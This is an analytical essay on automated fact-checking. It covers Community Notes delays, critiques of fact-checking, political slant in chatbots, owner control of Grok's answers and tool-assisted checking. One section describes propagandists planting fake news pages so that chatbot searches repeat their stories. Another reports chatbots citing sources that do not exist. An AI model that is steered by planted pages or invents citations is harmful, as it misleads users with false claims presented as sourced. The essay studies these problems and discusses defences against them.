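Laprevotte cites studies in which notes became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note then cuts the remaining reposts by 46%, it prevents only about 9% of all reposts (0.46 × 20%). *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports that only 13.5% of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life, roughly when it has had half of its eventual reach. No note ever appears on 91% of posts with at least one proposed note.

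Programs can shorten the wait for a note, but not the wait for a verdict on it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median post about health waited 10.4 hours for its first note, and the note then waited another 7.2 hours for a verdict. A program can write a note within minutes of receiving a post. The Community Writer proposed the first lasting note on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed one. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the longer people took to write a note, the less likely it was to succeed.

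Machine-written notes waited about as long for ratings as human ones. In Purnell's data, they took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict, compared with 6.3 for human notes, a difference that could be chance. Volunteers rate the notes, and their number does not grow because programs write more. Their number may even be shrinking. Indicator reports a study estimating that people wrote and rated fewer notes on X in the three months after the chatbot Grok arrived than they would have without its replies.

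Purnell suggests making better use of the existing ratings by sending raters first to notes from writers with a good record. If all 7,040 machine notes that lacked ratings got them, and raters approved them at each writer's usual rate, X would show about 6,200 more, roughly double the number in the seven months. That estimate is probably optimistic, because notes that few people rate may be worse or less needed.

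Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on both sides, as the evidence behind several notes that X has already shown. About a third of the undecided notes that failed only on their score had enough support to pass if more ratings of the same kind arrived. Many will never get them, since 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no ratings after their first day. In a replay of X's data, the new rule would have shown 35,945 extra notes, and a panel of raters approved of these about as often as of notes that only X's own rule had published. But when both rules published a note, the new one did so a median of only 0.9 hours sooner. Neither proposal would have put a note on the Los Angeles rumour, where raters responded but disagreed.

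## What automated verdicts could do to public debate

X never corrected the Los Angeles ballot rumour because its Community Notes need support from both sides. An automated fact-checker that did not need that agreement could have put a correction under the posts within minutes. It would have been right about that rumour, but it would publish its errors and judgement calls just as quickly, and readers would have little way to tell them from established facts.

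### Judgements presented as facts

Scholars were debating this problem long before fact-checking was automated. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the event. They argued that both habits assume facts are unambiguous and can't be disputed in good faith. A checker who assumes this can see a mismatch between a statement and the facts only as a lie. PolitiFact's Half True rating of Bernie Sanders's comparison of health spending shows the first habit. Sanders made one claim about Britain and another about France, and the rating alone doesn't tell readers which was wrong.

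Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken examples from organisations that do not check facts regularly or consistently, and had not measured how common the faults were. Amazeen's own study found high consistency in fact-checking. Later evidence supports this for claims with clear answers. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (2023) compared 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact and found only one conflicting verdict among 749 matching claims, after adjusting for minor differences in the ratings.

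Agreement among fact-checkers does not establish that they are accurate. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, argued that checkers who share political biases would also agree with each other. The same objection applies to automated fact-checking. Pavlíček and colleagues found that models from different companies often give the same wrong verdict, so agreement among models is weaker evidence than it seems.

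Agreement among fact-checkers also seems to depend on the kind of claim. Five Brazilian fact-checking groups often reached different verdicts on the same statements from the 2022 presidential debates, because they used different methods and interpreted the candidates' words differently. The claims a political fact-checking program has to handle are more like these debate statements than like the hoaxes Snopes often checks.

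Some critics object to particular labels. The conservative think tank AEI argues that "no evidence" is an opinion, because no person or program can search everything. It also calls "misleading" an opinion, citing a July 2025 article in which FactCheck.org applied that label to Donald Trump's justification for higher tariffs on European goods. According to AEI, the proof consisted of one economist's remark and vague references to other experts.

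This goes too far as a general rule. A checker who lists the places searched reports a fact about the search, and one who names the missing figure gives readers a reason they can test. But programs often skip that step, as DEFAME did when it turned its failed search for the picture of fish on power lines into a verdict.

Platforms have also enforced such judgements. Until May 2021, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made, although the evidence had never settled the question. A program that applied such a rule to every matching post would spread the mistake much further than one newspaper article could.

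Programs can answer part of the criticism better than journalists do. They can publish a separate verdict on each part of a compound statement with almost no extra work. They can also decline to rate predictions and disputed claims about causes, as Vlachos and Riedel did when they chose statements for their 2014 dataset. *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, by Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues, traces the criticism to three problems, including how checkers handle causes, and proposes practical measures instead of giving up fact-checking.

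None of AVeriTeC's four labels is for matters of judgement, so a program has to label such a claim "conflicting evidence" or "not enough evidence". The second label implies that more evidence would settle the matter, but more evidence would not settle a dispute between two economists who agree on every figure and disagree about whether a tariff is justified.

### Slant in sources and answers

DeVerna and colleagues found that the pages cited by OpenAI's search models leaned left. But *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that 57% of an Icelandic system's citations that could be matched to a surveyed news outlet went to outlets with right-leaning audiences. In 287 answers based on web search, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. Both studies measured the politics of a source's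 audience, which is a poor guide to the politics of any one article.

Some of the political lean probably comes from the underlying search engines. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier research in which Google tended to show more left-leaning sources, regardless of the searcher's politics.

Openly partisan outlets are easier to handle because a program can look up their reputation, but others imitate local newspapers. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) reported at least 51 sites, with names such as the Milwaukee Metro Times, that mixed local sports news with stories favouring Democratic candidates. On the conservative side, non-profits and political committees spent $14 million on the Metric Media network in 2021–22, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million*. The network also placed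 advertisements and made automated calls for campaigns. More recently, The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026) described a similar site, the Courier, whose stories largely match a conservative view of the news.

A program that judges a site by its name and layout would mistake sites that imitate local papers for real ones. A multi-hop program may also count the same story on five sites as five confirmations, even when one organisation runs them all.

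#### Complaints from the right

Just Facts, a conservative-leaning research group, ran the most detailed test from the right and describes it in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026). It wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, each designed to draw out a falsehood common on one side of politics, and put them to the paid versions of four chatbots. One was whether government funding per college student has risen since 2000, after inflation. Just Facts says it has risen 31%, and that Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders left out federal money when they claimed it had fallen. Another concerned Trump's statement that the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country. The United States ranked fifth of 36 developed nations in 2020.

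The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and the percentage of cited sources that existed and supported a valid answer.

| Chatbot | Questions on left-wing falsehoods | Questions on right-wing falsehoods | Valid sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 75 | 94 | 57 |
| Gemini | 76 | 91 | 49 |
| Grok | 84 | 73 | 32 |
| Claude | 81 | 91 | 44 |

Three chatbots did worse on left-wing falsehoods and Grok did worse on right-wing ones, but only ChatGPT's gap was statistically significant. The percentages and the published total of 74 wrong answers fit only one split, with 67 questions about left-wing falsehoods and 33 about right-wing ones. Grok's 73% accuracy on right-wing falsehoods therefore reflects nine mistakes.

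Just Facts fixed its plan in advance, published the questions and used new accounts, which makes the test easier to trust. But it also chose the falsehoods and wrote the answers. This matters, for example, in the question about college funding, where counting only state and local money is selective. PolitiFact's scale has ratings for claims that leave out such details, but a test that scores every answer as right or wrong does not.

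The results for sources are worse, and they do not depend on anyone's politics. Of the 419 sources the chatbots cited, 104 were pages that did not exist, 77 did not answer the question, and 15 stated the opposite of the chatbot's answer. Just Facts uploaded all the questions in one spreadsheet and asked for web addresses, which may have encouraged the chatbots to invent some. A chatbot that searches for one claim at a time would probably do better.

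Conservatives also complain about omissions. Fox News described asking three chatbots for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate. The answers largely left out a controversy over his old Reddit posts. The report also quotes the president of the Media Research Center, a conservative media watchdog. One question about one candidate is weak evidence of slant, but omission is a more plausible form of it than outright falsehood. Omission is also harder to detect, because every sentence in the answer can be true.

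#### Complaints from the left

Most complaints from the left concern Grok. In July 2025, users said its answers had shifted to the right, and one received an answer that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" (Fortune, 2025). To test the change, the New York Times put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to versions of Grok running on the instructions that its maker, xAI, had used at different times (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July, the answers to more than half of the questions had moved right, particularly on government and the economy. Answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025).

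Two tests from 2026 broadly support both sides' complaints. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right, according to The Star. A Washington Post analysis found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini presented both left- and right-leaning ones (Hindi, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

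Issues & Insights acknowledges that leaning one way on matters of opinion is different from getting facts wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, two chatbots that searched openly partisan outlets each still judged at least 80% of headlines correctly. Slant probably distorts verdicts on half-truths most, because those verdicts depend on which facts the program includes.

Labels on sources can help readers a little. NewsGuard (2026) has upgraded its browser extension to show a reliability score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. But some conservatives accuse NewsGuard itself of bias, so the scores will not reassure everyone. Developers could measure a fact-checking program's slant more directly by giving it each claim twice, attributed once to a Democrat and once to a Republican, and counting how often the verdict changes. They could also publish separate error rates for true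 and false claims from each party.

### Text planted for machines to find

A propagandist can exploit a chatbot's search by publishing dozens of pages that repeat an invented story. These pages can dominate the results if no reliable source has written about it. According to NPR, a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. AI programs have also made such pages cheaper to write, and at least one pro-Kremlin site has used them to increase its output.

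John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive working from Moscow, created fake local news sites. When NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in 2024, they repeated Dougan's false stories 32% of the time, citing the sites as reliable sources, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Check your sources* (2024). A year later, Euronews (2025) reported that some chatbots were citing Storm-1516 and Pravda, two Russian operations that create false news sites.

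NewsGuard's regular audits cover false news claims in general. The ten leading AI tools repeated them 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025 (*AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year*, 2025). In January 2026 the rate was more than 28% for 11 tools (*Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The January audit used only ten claims, so the choice of claims may explain part of any change. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells reliability data.

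None of these figures isolates the effect of planting, which would require asking the same chatbot the same question with and without the planted pages. The NPR and NewsGuard experiment comes somewhat closer because it also recorded sources. It found that AI answers and ordinary search results linked to state-controlled or state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. Such sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than where it succeeded. The sites may have caused the failures, or a shortage of reliable reporting on those stories may have caused both the links and the failures.

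One planted story was that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It came from a video that impersonated the French magazine Le Point, which had published no such report. Meta AI attributed the claim to Le Point and correctly added, but only in the sixth paragraph, that it had found no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story and thought that a respected magazine had reported it.

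Results in English may not hold in other languages. The newspaper Les Echos found that the French chatbot from Mistral repeated false information about France 58% of the time in English and 31% in French, according to Euronews. NPR reports that a study in Nature found that models described China's government more favourably when asked in Chinese. The government's control of the media probably explains this, because it shapes much of the Chinese text that models learn from, even if nobody plants text to influence chatbots.

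Chatbots can defend against planted stories by checking where they started. When NPR and NewsGuard asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, recommends telling a chatbot to look at the evidence again after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better.

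A developer can also restrict the search to approved sources. This keeps planted pages out, but the chatbot can then answer fewer questions, and someone has to choose the list. A better-supported defence is to publish accurate text that machines can read. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. DiResta found that many election offices block automated visitors. This makes planting easier, because the chatbot can read the false pages but not the offices' corrections.

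### Who controls the checker

SpaceX bought xAI, including X, in February 2026, according to VICE's *SpaceX Acquires xAI, Including Social Media Platform X (Formerly Twitter)*. Elon Musk's company now owns the platform where claims spread, the chatbot users ask about them, and the program that wrote about half of the notes X showed in June 2026. It also decides which posts other developers' note-writing programs receive. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI is heavily in debt and gets much of its revenue from Musk's other businesses, so xAI depends on its owner more than most news organisations depend on theirs.

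Musk has publicly tried to change one of Grok's answers. On 17 June 2025, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false" and that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and added, "Working on it". Another user then asked Grok if it agreed with Musk. Grok disagreed and cited a count of 267 incidents and 91 deaths from right-wing violence. Gizmodo reported the exchange in *Elon says he's working to fix Grok after AI disagrees with him*.

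Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok's original statement about political violence was accurate, and had been since at least 2001. The count depends on what qualifies as political violence, a caveat Grok's output had also included. For a claim like this, a careful checker would give the definition along with the figure.

In early July, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune that this explained the shift to the right. Grok also began posting antisemitic replies that month. A company can thus change thousands of answers a day by editing a few sentences, without retraining the model or telling readers. This control is imprecise, though. Grok had contradicted Musk in public, and the New York Times found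 that about a third of its answers had moved in the direction Musk was complaining about.

After NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had answered badly, Bing stopped producing summaries for those questions. Google said it had updated some of its responses. Both changes probably helped users, but users could not see that the companies had made them.

A company can also influence debate through its choice of claims, even if its verdicts are accurate. Suppose two parties each make 100 false statements. The checker examines 60 from the first party and 20 from the second, and correctly labels 90% of them false. It publishes 54 "false" verdicts against the first party and 18 against the second, so readers would reasonably conclude that the first party lies three times as much. Accuracy tests cannot detect this because they only measure verdicts on claims that have already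 been chosen.

Professional fact-checkers face the same objection, and PolitiFact answers it by explaining how it chooses statements. A platform could publish much more, including every post its program considered, its reason for skipping any of them, and the number of verdicts for each party. X already releases enough data for outsiders such as Laprevotte to rerun its Community Notes scoring. The Community Notes vote also limits X's owner, but the owner writes the rules for the vote and can change them.

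Keeping old versions of the instructions also helps outsiders see how a model's answers have changed. The New York Times could measure the shift in Grok's answers only because it could run the model with its earlier instructions. Outsiders have no comparable way to inspect changes made through training.

### Fewer professional checkers to learn from

Automated checkers rely heavily on the human fact-checkers they might replace. The models in DeVerna and colleagues' test did best when given summaries that included PolitiFact's ratings, and several chatbots corrected wrong answers after Full Fact published its articles.

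Fact-checkers have lost an important source of money. Meta used to pay outside organisations to check posts on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram, but in 2025 it ended the programme in the United States and turned to notes written by users, as X had done. Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's long-serving fact-checker, left the paper the same year. The organisations that remain are small. Full Fact, one of the best known in Europe, has a little over 40 staff.

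People want far more checks than fact-checking organisations could provide. Based on Wack and Warren's sample, users asked Grok to check posts about 240,000 times a month in early 2026. Each month's total was nearly ten times the number of checks PolitiFact has published since 2007.

Chatbots could also weaken the organisations they draw on. A reader who gets PolitiFact's finding from a chatbot has less reason to donate to PolitiFact or visit its site, where they would see its advertising. If that leads to fewer fact-checks, chatbots will have less to copy. This will matter most for new claims, which models cannot check from memory. Planted stories would also be challenged less often.

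Automated systems do not depend entirely on published fact-checks. DEFAME reached an accuracy of about 70% in tests that blocked its access to fact-checking sites, though some fact-checkers' findings still reached it through other pages. Programs can also use official statistics, court records and transcripts, which do not come from fact-checkers, but they cannot phone a press secretary.

### Tools for checkers instead of verdicts for the public

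Many of these risks come from publishing automated verdicts. A program can instead help a fact-checker by finding statements worth checking, matching them to earlier checks and collecting documents, while leaving the judgement to someone readers can hold responsible.

Full Fact began developing tools of this kind years ago. One, Live, compares statements with a database of verified facts in real time, and another, Trends, tracks how a false claim spreads. DiResta's bot for the 2026 midterms also leaves the decision to a person, since no note goes out without DiResta's approval.

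Matching new statements to existing fact-checks is probably the most useful job to automate now. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, a simple search put the right PolitiFact article among the first six results 98% of the time. A professional can see at once whether an article fits the new statement, but the models often failed to recognize when none of the articles did. Finding statements worth checking is less reliable. Even GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.69 at identifying the debate statements that annotators considered worth checking, so an editor who read only its list would miss some.

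Researchers usually report how accurate such tools are, but seldom how many hours they save. Comparing DEFAME's four minutes with a professional's working day is a poor way to estimate the time saved, because someone still has to check its sources, call the speaker and write the article.

A convincing mistake can still mislead the person in charge. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Fact-checkers have more practice, but a tired one near a deadline might accept a fluent draft as readily as anyone else. A tool can reduce the risk by showing the evidence and withholding its verdict, since people in the experiment who saw only the source paragraphs were not misled in this way.

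Under this approach, most questions would get no answer from a checker. People who receive no verdict will search for one, and ordinary search results did worse than chatbots in NPR's test. A rule against public machine verdicts could therefore leave some readers worse off.

Handling claims differently by type would avoid part of that loss. When a statement matches a published check or an official page, a program could answer immediately and link to the source. When the claim is new, it could show the evidence without a rating, and it could pass claims that many people are asking about to a human checker. Someone would still have to decide how close a match must be, for example when a politician repeats an old claim with one figure changed.
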